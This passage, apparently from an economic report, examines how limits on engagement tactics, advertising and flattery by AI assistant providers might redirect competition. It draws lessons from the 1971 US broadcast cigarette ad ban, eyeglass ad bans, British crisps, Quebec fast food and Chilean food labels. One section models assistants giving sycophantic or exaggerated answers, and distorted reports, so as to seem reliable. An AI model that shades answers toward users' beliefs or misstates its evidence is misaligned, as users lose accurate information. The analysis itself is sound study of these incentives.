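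A provider faces a similar choice about how to use its engineers' time, with new users as the reward. Suppose a month of the team's work would win 50,000 users from rivals if spent on notifications, 40,000 if spent on accuracy, and 30,000 if spent on a more flattering tone. The provider chooses notifications. A rule that bans them redirects the team's work to accuracy.

If the flattering tone instead wins 45,000 users, the same ban leads the team to work on flattery and not on accuracy. To predict the effect of a limit, a regulator therefore needs to know which remaining tactic wins the most users for its cost.

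The provider may also cut its total effort. Suppose each additional month of work is harder to staff, so that the first costs as much as 5,000 users are worth, the second as much as 10,000, and so on. Before the ban, the provider pays for ten months of work on notifications. After the ban, it pays for eight months of work on accuracy and keeps the rest of the money. The ban therefore softens competition somewhat as well as redirecting it.

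The ban helps accuracy here because the two tasks require time from the same engineers. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks where doing one makes the other easier. If a company uses the same data and experiments to improve accuracy and to increase engagement, banning the engagement work could make accuracy harder to improve.

They also find that an employer should restrict outside activities most severely when performance in the main job is hard to measure. Users notice warmth immediately but often can't tell whether an answer is accurate, so the reward for accuracy is weak, and a firm that loses one way of pleasing people will probably look for another. This favors broad limits over bans on single features. Independent tests could also help if they made accuracy easier for users to see.

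A firm that loses one source of revenue may recover only part of it from another. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated thirty car-rental markets in which language models played the customers, their assistants and the sellers. When assistants helped customers avoid extra fees, sellers recovered about 55% of the lost fee revenue through higher daily rates, although the estimate is imprecise. The sellers were rental companies facing better-informed customers, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI providers would recover.

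Limits could also affect the number of advertisements. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a platform may show fewer ads when its rival becomes more addictive, even though the rival then attracts fewer visits. A limit on the rival's addictiveness would remove that pressure, and the platform might then show more ads again.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

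*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that a company could have a reason to make its assistant sycophantic even if nobody rewards agreement.

In this model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, and the user doesn't know whether the claim holds for their topic. The company wants to keep the user from concluding that it doesn't. A reliable assistant relies mostly on its own evidence, so its answers often differ a lot from what the user expected. An unreliable one should stay closer to the user's view, which the model treats as a sensible starting point, so it has to exaggerate its differences from that view to look reliable.

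In an example from Cheng and Reshidi, the best estimate would give the assistant's evidence a weight of 0.97 if the assistant were as good as advertised, but gives the actual assistant's evidence a weight of only 0.3. Suppose the actual assistant's honest estimate is 10 points above what the user expected. By the paper's formulas, the company does best if the assistant reports an estimate about 18 points above the user's expectation when users never check answers, 11.9 points above when they check a quarter of them, and 10.6 points above when they check all of them.

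Users may instead check mainly the answers that surprise them. They then rarely check answers close to what they already believe, so the company can gain by moving answers toward those beliefs. In the example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer toward one in four for a very surprising one. About 85% of the assistant's estimates are then closer to the user's view than its evidence justifies.

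Firms would still have this motive if they stopped rewarding agreement in training. A limit on measured sycophancy could address it, but firms might replace sycophancy with exaggeration unless the test also detected exaggeration. The model shows that such a motive is possible, but it isn't evidence that any company reasons this way. A/B tests that select for retention could still lead to similar behavior without anyone planning it.

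In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot without knowing which one it was, then chose whether to keep it for a later task. They showed no demand for more sycophancy than the baseline model already had. This is consistent with companies having already found the level of sycophancy that users prefer. If they have, a company that reduced sycophancy slightly should lose few users, even if its rivals didn't follow. A company that reduced it a lot could still lose many, because the participants' choices don't show that people dislike sycophancy in general.

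### Steering by rival providers

Some theorists are more optimistic about competition. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by different drug companies. Each assistant favors both good treatment and its sponsor's drug. No single assistant shares the doctor's goals, but the average of the assistants' goals matches them because the biases toward different drugs cancel out.

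Collina and colleagues prove that if the doctor evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one, the doctor does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant. If the doctor were doing much worse, the sponsors' average payoff would also be lower than it could be, so at least one sponsor would gain by offering an honest assistant and winning the doctor's business.

The result requires that some weighted average of the providers' goals be close to the user's goal. This is plausible when each provider steers people toward a different product. It is much less plausible when every provider optimizes for engagement, because any average of their goals then includes longer conversations. Competition may therefore restrain steering toward particular products more than it restrains tactics that keep people talking.

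*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users with different goals. If providers can tailor their assistants to each user, and the providers' goals meet a similar condition, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, the market can settle into a state where the assistants reveal nothing useful. A provider may withhold information from everyone because some users would use it in ways the provider dislikes. A ban on personalization could therefore leave users worse off, even though personalization also makes assistants harder to leave.

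Both results assume that people know how good each assistant is for them and choose accordingly. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) examines platforms that report on the options they recommend. A new platform can add better options, but if nobody checks the reports, it is an equilibrium for every platform to distort its reports as much as possible. So adding competitors need not make recommendations more honest, though the result doesn't establish that platforms would reach this equilibrium.

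### Does advertising pay for quality?

A limit on advertising could also change how much a provider spends on its assistant. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides, for each question, whether to attach an ad to the answer. The provider weighs the immediate revenue against the chance of keeping the user and later selling them a subscription. Better rivals make users harder to keep, so the provider shows fewer ads. But the model includes rivals only as a more attractive alternative for users, and they don't adjust their own ads. The result also depends on users noticing the ads and reacting to them, which they might not do if a payment influenced the answer itself without disclosure.

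*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single provider that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. Ads make answers less useful, but better answers make ads more valuable, so advertising gives the provider a reason to improve its cheaper plans. In one calculated example, where the maximum amount of advertising removes nine-tenths of an answer's usefulness, users' total surplus is 0.032 with no limit on advertising, 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum, and 0.042 with a complete ban.

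The moderate cap makes the cheap plans more useful. Subscribers then have a better alternative, so the provider has to offer them a better deal. When the cap is much tighter, advertising brings in too little to justify serving many of the people who value quality least. Ji and colleagues also find that if the provider already gives some people no useful service, introducing even a slight limit makes users as a group worse off.

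Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. In their model, more profitable advertising leads a platform to invest less in its content. The platform gives more content to people who would pay little, so that it can show them ads. The better this content is, the less other customers will pay for a premium plan, so the platform has a reason to limit quality.

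The models give different results largely because they value ads differently. Ji and colleagues assume that better answers raise advertising revenue, while in the main model of Ichihashi and colleagues, an ad earns the same whatever content it accompanies. The first assumption seems closer to how assistants work, since they can use a detailed conversation to choose an ad, but Ji and colleagues assume the size of this effect rather than measure it. Neither model includes rival providers, so neither can show whether a limit would soften competition.

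### How well the attention models fit assistants

The model in *Addictive Platforms* best fits free, advertising-funded assistants. Subscription providers mostly need people to return, and long sessions can cost them money because every message uses computing power. The model's assumption that users can join several platforms is realistic, since many active users already divide their time among assistants.

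It is harder to say whether attention is scarce in the relevant sense. Assistants are still gaining users and uses, and people would otherwise spend some of that time on search engines or sleep. Total use can therefore grow, which makes it more likely that competition restrains addictiveness. A companion chatbot that competes with similar services for a lonely user's evening may be closer to the case with 0.6 units of attention.

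The model also treats addictiveness as bad for everyone. Ichihashi and Kim show that competition improves services when a feature raises both the value of joining and the desire to keep using the service. An assistant's memory may be such a feature for someone managing a long project, but addictive for someone who can't stop confiding in the assistant. A cap on memory would then hurt the first user and help the second, and a model with a single user can't capture this tradeoff.

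Another problem is that users in the model see how addictive each platform is before joining, but a real provider can change its assistant after people have built up months of history with it. Those users then have to decide whether to leave, which is harder than deciding not to join.

The most important assumption is that users foresee their own habits. Suppose instead that the user in the example believes both platforms have *d* = 0, when both have chosen 0.2. The user joins both, spends all 0.6 units of attention, and ends up with a surplus of about −0.110, which is worse than using neither. The threat of losing this user doesn't restrain the platforms, because the user chooses without noticing that *d* is above 0. Limiting people to one platform wouldn't restrain the platforms either.

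Usage data may not reveal the mistake. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people whose reflective and impulsive preferences conflict, facing an algorithm that maximizes engagement or, in the case of a language model, human approval. What people consume once they are engaged is not evidence of what they want on reflection, because they did not choose it deliberately.

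## What happened after the United States banned broadcast cigarette advertising

A federal ban took cigarette commercials off American television and radio on January 2, 1971. Until then, the six companies that dominated the market had spent more than two-thirds of their advertising money on broadcasting, mostly to take smokers from one another. The ban stopped all of them on the same day, so economists have used it to study what firms do when a rule ends such a contest. The test is imperfect because most anti-smoking messages went off the air at the same time.

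### Why the companies were ready to leave television

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, an anti-smoking campaigner, wrote to a New York television station asking for time to answer its cigarette commercials, according to Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. The "fairness doctrine" then required a station that aired one side of a controversial issue to air the other side too, free if necessary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, applied the doctrine to cigarette commercials in 1967, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1968. Stations had to give the case against smoking a significant amount of time, though not equal time. The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) puts the usual ratio at about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette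 commercials, and values the airtime donated between 1967 and 1971 at nearly $200 million.

Six radio companies sued to overturn the ban, but Judge Gasch, writing for the majority in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), ruled against them. Judge J. Skelly Wright explained in his dissent that no cigarette company could stop advertising alone without losing ground to its rivals, yet every dollar it spent put more anti-smoking messages on the air, which drove away customers. Leaving the air together would therefore save the cigarette companies the cost of their campaigns, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and also remove most of the anti-smoking messages.

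In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, made the Senate an offer on behalf of the nine American cigarette manufacturers. According to Time's *Tobacco*, the companies would stop advertising on television and radio at the end of that year if broadcasters agreed, and by September 1970 in any case. The broadcasters, who earned about $225 million a year from cigarette advertising, wanted to phase the advertisements out over three years instead.

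The cigarette companies did seek antitrust protection. Wright's dissent cites the Senate hearing, where they requested an exemption so that they could agree to stop broadcast advertising without risking prosecution for restraint of trade. Time adds that they feared broadcasters would sue them for collusion and claim triple damages. Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, describes the exemption as the only condition on their offer to stop. Congress made the exemption unnecessary in April 1970 by passing a law that banned the advertising. The same law kept states from regulating cigarette advertising more strictly and delayed action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising.

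The industry helped bring about the ban, but it was under pressure from regulators. The FCC was already threatening to order cigarette commercials off the air, and the FTC wanted health warnings in every advertisement, so the companies might have lost television on worse terms. Still, investors had seen before that that a ban could raise profits. Doron cites a 1968 report by the stockbroker Smith, Barney, which estimated that a broadcast ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Liggett & Myers and Lorillard.

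The manufacturers asked for antitrust immunity again in 1997, as part of a proposed settlement of lawsuits over smoking. FTC staff calculated that about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination would go to the manufacturers. Prices rose sharply after 46 states reached a settlement with the industry in 1998. In *Public Policy and Market Competition*, Ciliberto and Kuminoff could not reject the hypothesis that the firms were colluding on price. This is far from proof of collusion, but it is a reason to have a regulator impose a limit instead of letting rivals negotiate one.

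### Where the advertising money went

The companies reported the following advertising expenditure to the FTC, in millions of dollars.

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 14.7 | 59.3 | 80.5 |
| Magazines | 49.5 | 98.3 | 114.6 |
| Outdoor and transit | 11.7 | 60.6 | 71.4 |
| Other | 21.4 | 31.2 | 40.3 |
| Total | 314.7 | 251.6 | 306.8 |

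Total spending fell by a fifth in 1971. Broadcast spending dropped by $215 million, but spending on everything else rose by $152 million, so about 71% of the money had moved to other media within a year.

A broader measure of spending, which includes payments to retailers and other promotions, was $361 million in 1970 and $491 million in 1975. Consumer prices rose by almost 40% over those five years, so real spending was roughly back to its 1970 level. Spending reached $639 million in 1976, well above the 1970 level even after adjusting for inflation.

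Simple models in which firms choose their advertising only once do not easily explain the recovery. Qi (2013), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, explained it with a model in which firms compete year after year. Qi attributed 74% of the increase after the ban to industry dynamics, meaning the way firms' advertising responds over time to their rivals and to the state of the market, and 26% to firms learning what the remaining media could do. An earlier version, Qi (2011), notes that the data include confidential company records made public by tobacco lawsuits. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the raw figures clearly show the recovery. In 1972, the ban would have appeared to have cut the industry's advertising permanently.

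The fairness doctrine didn't apply to newspapers and magazines, so cigarette companies that moved their advertising to print could advertise without triggering anti-smoking messages in response. Magazines that carried cigarette advertisements also covered smoking and health less than other magazines did. This doesn't prove that advertisers' money made editors cut their coverage, since the people running those magazines may already have been less interested in the subject.

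The radio companies pointed to the shift of cigarette advertising to print and argued in court that it was arbitrary to ban the commercials on the air while allowing advertisements in print. Judge Gasch answered that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. American law therefore allowed a partial limit even though the shift was already visible.

### Profits and competition

Spending fell by $63 million in 1971 while cigarette sales rose, so profits probably increased at first. It is less clear whether they stayed higher. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several indicators of competition before and after the ban and concluded that it had reduced competition. He also found a significant increase in the industry's profits. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) reached a similar conclusion using an event study, which measures how a company's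 shares move relative to the rest of the market when relevant news breaks. However, Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) used the same method and found no evidence that the ban had raised tobacco companies' stock returns.

Event studies are poorly suited to this ban because news of it emerged gradually. The broker's report appeared in 1968, the FCC made its threat early in 1969, the companies made their offer that July, and the law followed in April 1970. Investors may have adjusted their expectations before whichever date a researcher picks. Any jump in share prices would also reflect several benefits, including the end of the anti-smoking messages and protection from stricter state rules, so researchers couldn't use it to tell how much the companies gained from ending their advertising contest.

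Studies of how smokers and firms behaved give some support to Eckard's finding on competition. In *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, Gallet (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after 1971, but that it had stimulated competition before the ban. This is close to the definition of combative advertising. It also fits a Philip Morris executive's statement, quoted by Doron, that television advertising was meant to switch people between brands, though the executive had an obvious reason to say so, since the alternative was to admit recruiting new smokers.

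Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became more attached to the brand they already bought, because they stopped learning about and trying new brands. This attachment weakens competition, but demand also became more sensitive to price, which strengthens it. They compared the years before and after the ban, but the 1970s also brought high inflation and mandatory health warnings in cigarette advertisements, either of which could have changed how smokers chose.

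Holak and Reddy raise the possibility that the ban kept out new firms, and Doron counts this among the industry's main gains. Doraszelski and Markovich's model also predicts this effect when a restriction leaves only expensive ways to reach customers. The industry's history makes the effect hard to test. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, describes a stable group of six sellers from the 1930s onward. New firms had not established themselves even when they could advertise on television, so their absence afterward is weak evidence that the ban kept them out.

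### Did people smoke less?

Cigarette sales after the ban looked disappointing. Sales per adult had fallen from 4,175 cigarettes in 1967 to 3,969 in 1970, while anti-smoking messages were on the air. They rose to 3,982 in 1971 and 4,112 in 1973, and didn't fall below the 1970 level again until 1978. Senator Frank Moss, one of the ban's leading supporters, wanted above all to protect young people who had not yet started smoking, but according to Doron, young people took up smoking in growing numbers after 1971.

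The loss of the anti-smoking messages is the most obvious explanation. Stations had been obliged to air them only because they aired cigarette commercials, so the obligation ended with the commercials. Stations could still run the messages by choice, and Judge Butzner held in 1971 that those that did so did not have to give the tobacco industry time to reply. But the large campaign on free airtime was mostly over, and health groups couldn't afford to replace it.

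The National Cancer Institute reports an estimate that anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while the companies' advertising had increased it by 95. By that estimate, removing both should have raised smoking by about 436 cigarettes per person per year. The actual rise was 13 in the first year and 143 by 1973. Some messages continued, and growing awareness of the risks was probably reducing smoking anyway, so the estimated direction of the effect may be right even if the size looks too large.

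Wright also blamed the law for the upturn, but the dissent dates the end of the commercials and messages to January 1970, a year too early. Total consumption rose from 528.9 billion cigarettes in 1969 to 536.4 billion in 1970, while both were still on the air. Population growth accounts for this increase, since sales per adult fell slightly that year, but the increase makes the turning point less sharp than Wright believed.

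So the ban can't show what would happen to smoking if cigarette advertising disappeared and nothing else changed. It does show that a safeguard attached to the activity it is meant to counter can be lost when that activity is banned. For example, if a law required companion chatbots to include a warning in every message that invites users back, a later ban on those messages would remove the warnings too.

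### Health claims and safer cigarettes

Earlier restrictions on cigarette advertising had a more visible effect on the product. Calfee, a former FTC economist, argues in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) that FTC rules against health claims stopped companies from competing to make less harmful cigarettes.

The argument starts from business stealing. Suppose a frightening advertisement about smoking shrinks the whole market by 5%, but also moves 1% of the original market from rival brands to the advertiser's filter cigarette. A company that began with 6% of the market ends up with sales equal to 6.7% of the original total, while one that began with 30% falls to 29.5%. Scaring smokers therefore increases a small company's sales but reduces a large company's.

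Calfee found this pattern in cigarette advertising from the early 1950s, after new studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Lorillard, which had 6% of the market, launched the filter brand Kent in 1952 and promised "health protection". Philip Morris claimed that its cigarette "takes the fear out of smoking". All four smaller manufacturers advertised this way, but the two largest never did. Cigarette sales per person fell 3% in 1953 and another 6% in 1954.

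The FTC circulated draft guidelines in 1954 and issued them the next year. The guidelines prohibited references to lungs, throats and doctors, but allowed companies to advertise taste and pleasure. Within months the advertisements were cheerful again, and sales recovered.

In 1957 independent tests showed that most filter cigarettes delivered about as much tar as unfiltered ones. Companies then competed on published tar figures, in what became known as the Tar Derby, and average tar and nicotine levels fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959. The FTC then negotiated an industry-wide agreement to drop such claims, arguing that they implied unproven health benefits, and the decline almost stopped. *Reader's Digest* tested leading brands in 1961 and 1963 and found no significant change. The FTC reversed its policy in 1966, and in 1970 it obtained pledges from all six manufacturers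 to print tar and nicotine figures in their advertisements.

The timing supports Calfee's claim that the rules weakened competition over tar. The main objection is that many of the "safer" cigarettes weren't safer. Calfee himself reports that filter brands grew from 10% of the market in 1954 to 35% in 1957, even though most filters did little, and that Kent delivered six times as much tar in 1955 as in 1952. He answers that the FTC's rules had kept tar figures out of advertisements, so smokers couldn't see that the filters were getting worse.

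That answer doesn't cover the later low-tar brands, whose figures were public. Doron pointed out in 1979 that people smoked more of them to get the same nicotine, and that the figures left out other harmful substances, such as carbon monoxide. Calfee wrote that death rates had fallen roughly in proportion to tar levels, but a US government review in 2001 found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

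Calfee's 1985 paper recounts that in 1981 the two largest cigarette manufacturers complained that the FTC's tests were inaccurate for the new filter on Barclay, a low-tar brand made by Brown & Williamson. Liggett & Myers sided with Brown & Williamson and suggested that the FTC stop testing altogether, saying the figures were deceptive for most brands.

Calfee's history shows that limiting persuasion can remove a reason to improve a product, at least on the measure that firms advertise. It doesn't show that smokers lost a safer cigarette. AI providers might likewise compete to advertise the lowest score on a sycophancy test. Banning such claims could slow improvement in the scores, but allowing them would help users only if the test reflected how the assistant behaves with users.

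### Which of the four results it was

The broadcast ban mainly led to substitution. Cigarette companies moved most of the money to other advertising within a year, and all of it was back in advertising by the middle of the decade. Competition probably also softened somewhat, especially in the first years. The companies kept part of what they saved, which Doron presumes they used to diversify into other businesses, and smokers tried fewer new brands. There was no visible concealment, since anyone with a television could check whether the commercials had stopped.

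Two developments could be signs of redirection, but neither is convincing. The first is the growth of cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less, from 3.8% of sales in 1971 to 56% in 1981. However, the FTC had allowed tar claims again well before the ban. The companies also had a separate reason to promote these brands, which cost less to make because they contained about half as much tobacco, by an estimate that Doron cites.

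The second sign is lower prices. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) shows that manufacturers spent $8.01 billion on advertising and promotion that year, 85.9% of it on discounts to retailers and wholesalers. The discounts came to about 79 cents per pack of twenty. Manufacturers spent $4.9 million on magazine advertising. They may have shifted money from persuasion to price cuts, but half a century had passed since the broadcast ban, and later restrictions had closed many other advertising outlets. A company can also raise its list price before discounting it, so a large discount doesn't necessarily mean smokers pay less.

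The broadcast ban is a single case. It shows that a partial limit can lose much of its effect on spending within a few years and that the restricted firms may welcome it, but not how often this happens. The ban applied to every American manufacturer from the same day, so there was no unrestricted company to compare them with. AI providers in a growing market may also behave differently from six long-established firms selling an addictive product. Finally, broadcast advertising was separate from the cigarette itself, whereas flattery is part of an assistant's answers.

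## Restrictions on advertising and selling in other markets

Governments have also banned price advertising by opticians and fast-food commercials aimed at children, required warnings on food packets, and capped credit card fees. Several of these rules affected only some sellers or buyers, so economists had the comparison group that the cigarette ban lacked.

### Eyeglasses

By 1963 about three-quarters of American states restricted the advertising of eyeglasses. Some banned only the mention of prices, while others banned nearly all advertising, including window displays and handbills. Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, used a national health survey from that year to compare what people had paid. Buyers in six states with a complete ban paid an average of $33.04, about 25% more than the $26.34 paid in eleven states and the District of Columbia with no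 restrictions. Adjusting for buyers' income, age, sex and family size widened the gap slightly, to $7.48.

The price difference was much larger between the extremes. Buyers paid $37.48 in North Carolina, which had long banned the advertising, and $17.98 in Texas and the District of Columbia. But North Carolina had other laws that pushed prices up, so Benham treats this difference as an upper bound on the effect of the advertising ban.

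The bans probably raised prices by keeping out large, low-priced sellers. A shop that makes a small profit on each pair of glasses has to sell a lot of them, so it needs customers from all over the city. If it can't advertise, most of those people never hear of it and keep buying from more expensive shops nearby. In the survey, 36% of people in states that allowed advertising had gone to a clinic or commercial firm, against 15% in states with a complete ban. Several chains told Benham that they wouldn't enter a state that banned advertising, whatever its other rules. One large firm put its advertising cost at about $2 a pair, well below the difference in price.

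States that banned only price advertising had prices just $1.32 higher than states with no restrictions. This suggests that knowing a big shop exists may be enough to keep prices low. However, the result depends on the buyers from New York. Without them, the effect of banning price advertising would have been about as large as that of a complete ban.

Sellers in the restrictive states also took in more money as a group, because people there spent more on eye care overall. The restrictions softened competition, and the profession seems to have understood this. An optometrist in the District of Columbia told Benham that advertising restrictions would be the first item on the agenda if optometrists ever gained control there.

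One objection is that states with advertising bans also had other rules that kept chains out. Benham found that controlling for the number of optometrists and opticians per person left the result essentially unchanged, but this doesn't account for every kind of rule. *The Effect of Commercial Practice Restrictions* (Haas-Wilson, 1986) lists several, including limits on branch offices and trade names. By 1980, 37 states had rules on whether ordinary companies could employ optometrists. Any of these rules could have raised prices even if advertising had been legal.

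Changes over time in other markets are therefore useful evidence. In 1978 a newspaper strike stopped much of the supermarket advertising in Queens, New York. Glazer (1981) found that the prices of a few commonly advertised groceries rose there relative to Long Island, then returned to normal when the strike ended. After the Supreme Court overturned Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices in 1996, Milyo and Waldfogel (1999) found that stores that advertised substantially cut the prices of the products they advertised, but other prices hardly changed. Kobayashi and Muris, in *I Can See Clearly Now*, add that prices fell when American professions lost their advertising bans. Muris had chaired the FTC, which campaigned against those bans, but the finding agrees in direction with the other studies.

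### What happened to the quality of eye examinations

Optometrists defended the advertising bans by arguing that patients can't judge the quality of an eye examination. If advertising were legal, they said, some sellers would lower their prices and then examine patients less carefully, and careful optometrists would have to do the same or close. The argument is relevant to AI assistants because their users often can't judge the accuracy of an answer either.

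FTC economists tested it by sending trained customers to optometrists. For *Effects of Restrictions on Advertising and Commercial Practice in the Professions* (Bond, Kwoka and colleagues, 1980), nineteen survey interviewers learned at a college of optometry to recognize each part of an eye examination. They then bought examinations, and in most cases glasses, in cities with different rules, and recorded which tests the optometrist performed. A weighted index turned these records into a score out of 100. Two optometry schools also checked the prescriptions and glasses without knowing who had supplied them.

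| | Price of examination and glasses | Thoroughness score |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive cities, all optometrists | $94.46 | 58.5 |
| Open cities, all optometrists | $70.72 | 61.6 |
| Open cities, non-advertisers | $73.44 | 70.0 |
| Open cities, advertisers | $63.57 | 47.4 |
| Open cities, large chains | $61.37 | 51.6 |

The price comparison covers only the most and least restrictive cities, while the scores cover a wider group. All the figures are adjusted for other differences between the cities. Open cities had large chains as well as advertising, so the study measures the combined effect of the two.

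The optometrists were partly right, since advertisers and chains did give less thorough examinations. But the advertisers and chains didn't drive out careful competitors. More than half of the optometrists in open cities didn't advertise, and 23% of all optometrists there scored at least 80, compared with 15% in restrictive cities. Hurried examinations were at least as common under the bans, but patients there paid full price for them and couldn't use advertising as a clue to who gave them. The schools approved 88% of the prescriptions from open cities and 82% from restrictive ones, which is not a significant difference.

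Kwoka (1984) reanalyzed the FTC's data, using the length of the examination as the measure of quality, and found the same pattern. Advertisers gave shorter examinations than optometrists in restrictive markets, non-advertisers gave longer ones, and average quality seemed higher where advertising was legal. Parker (1995) disputed this last finding using other measures. The thoroughness scores also have a weakness, because they record which tests an optometrist performed, not whether the optometrist would have found a disease.

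Limits on AI providers could raise prices, as bans on eyeglass advertising did, if they also stopped providers from telling people about prices, privacy or test scores. New providers with low prices would be harmed most. A ban on goodbye messages that make users feel guilty for leaving carries much less of this risk, because those messages don't help users find a better assistant.

### Crisps in Britain

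Television commercials for crisps (potato chips in the United States) mostly build brands. Britain hasn't banned them outright, but *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets* (Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell, 2016) simulates a ban.

They started by estimating who had seen which commercials. They knew when each of 144,898 crisp advertisements had aired in 2009 and 2010, and an annual survey by Kantar, a market research company, recorded which shows and channels households watched. From this they calculated each household's weekly exposure to each brand. They assumed that the effect of a commercial fades by 10% a week:

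exposure stock this week = 0.9 × last week's stock + advertising seen this week.

They then compared these figures with the households' purchases. Suppose two similar households shop in the same month, but one watches *Coronation Street* on a commercial channel and the other watches *EastEnders* on the BBC, which carries no advertisements. If the first household buys more Walkers crisps after Walkers advertises during its show, the extra purchases are probably due to the advertising. The calculation controls for anything that affects a brand's sales to a whole demographic group at that time, such as an increase in demand among families with children.

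In the model, shoppers choose among 37 crisp products, other junk food and healthier food. Advertising can change how much they like a brand, how much they care about its price and how much they care about health. It can also raise or lower the sales of rival brands.

The last step was to work out how firms would reprice. Dubois and colleagues couldn't see the firms' costs, so they inferred them by assuming that each firm had already chosen its most profitable prices. For a firm with a single product, the rule is

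(price − cost) / price = 1 / *e*,

where *e* is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. The actual calculation allows for firms with many products. They then set all advertising to zero and solved for the new prices.

*The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2017) estimates that the ban would cut the quantity of crisps sold by 15.2% if prices stayed the same. But advertising had made shoppers less sensitive to price, so firms would have a reason to charge less once it stopped. The average price would fall by 4%, and a large pack of Walkers' standard crisps would go from £2.79 to £2.62. Sales would then end up only 9.7% lower, so the price cuts would undo about a third of the reduction. This is the price effect in Motta's model, which the paper summarizes as "banning competition in advertising intensifies competition in prices".

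In the simulation, many of the shoppers who give up crisps buy other junk food instead. This is also a form of redirection, and it is a problem for a government that wants people to eat fewer crisps.

The advertising moved some sales between brands, but it also increased total crisp sales. If Pringles alone stopped advertising, it would lose 4.45% of its sales, but Walkers' standard brand would gain nothing detectable and total crisp sales would fall by 0.41%. Some brands also benefit from a rival's commercials. If Walkers stopped advertising its standard brand, sales of Golden Wonder, a smaller brand, would fall by about 1%. These figures therefore don't apply directly to persuasion that only moves users between providers.

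These results come from a simulation that keeps the recipes and the range of products fixed, so it couldn't have found an improvement in quality. It also removes all advertising at once and doesn't let firms adopt another form of persuasion, whereas the cigarette companies could turn to print. Price was therefore the only thing the firms could change. The simulation is good evidence that a ban would put pressure on prices, but weaker evidence that actual firms would respond mainly by changing prices.

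### Fast food in Quebec

Since 1980, Quebec has banned advertising aimed at children for products such as toys and fast food. Dhar and Baylis studied the ban's effects using household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992. According to *Study*, a University of Illinois news release on the research, they compared French-speaking households with English-speaking ones, which the ban was less likely to affect. They used further comparison groups to separate the ban's effects from those of other differences between the two communities.

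They found that the ban reduced the chance that a household bought fast food in a given week by 13%. The abstract, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In the Name of Freedom, Advertising That Targets Children Must Become Illegal*, gives this figure for the propensity to buy, though some accounts describe it as a fall in spending. UBC's *Quebec legislation reduces fast food consumption* (2012) puts the total reduction in fast food consumption at US$88 million a year, in 2010 dollars.

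The estimated drop in how often families bought fast food implies that the advertising had been enlarging the market, not just moving children between burger chains. The surveys began four years after the law, so they can't compare the same households before and after it. The estimate is evidence that a ban may reduce consumption, but it doesn't show whether restaurants began competing through prices or menus instead.

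### Warning labels in Chile

Chile's food labelling law comes closest to making companies compete on the product itself. Since July 2016, any packaged food that exceeds a set limit for calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium has had to carry a "high in" warning on the front for each limit it exceeds. At the same time, Chile restricted advertising of labelled foods to children under 14 and made manufacturers remove cartoon characters from the packets. Kellogg's and PepsiCo challenged the law in court and lost.

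Manufacturers could avoid the label by changing their recipes, and Barahona and colleagues (2023) found substantial reformulation, with products clustering just below the thresholds. The health benefit in the cereal market was modest. *How Do Nutritional Warning Labels Affect Prices?* (Pachali, Kotschedoff and colleagues) cites an estimate by Alé-Chilet and Moshary that reformulation cut the calories people bought in cereal by about 4%, with no significant change in sugar. In 2017, 61% of breakfast cereals still carried a label.

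None of the major cereals that Pachali and colleagues studied changed its recipe enough to gain or lose a label. They cite American research that found brands with small market shares were more likely to improve their nutrition after labelling became compulsory, probably because manufacturers don't like to change a popular recipe. Changing a popular AI assistant carries a similar risk, as OpenAI found when users complained about GPT-5's cooler tone. A label on AI assistants might therefore change small providers' products before it changed the ones most people use.

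Using the purchases of 1,442 households, Pachali and colleagues found that cereals with warning labels became more expensive, although one might expect a warning to lower prices by reducing demand. In their simulations, most unlabelled cereals became cheaper.

They explain this by looking at who stopped buying. Suppose a cereal costs $2 to make. Sixty customers will pay up to $3 for it and forty will pay up to $4. At $3 the firm sells to everyone and earns $100, while at $4 it earns only $80, so it charges $3. Now a warning label drives away forty of the sixty customers who would pay only $3. The firm would earn $60 at $3 but still earn $80 at $4, so it raises the price to $4.

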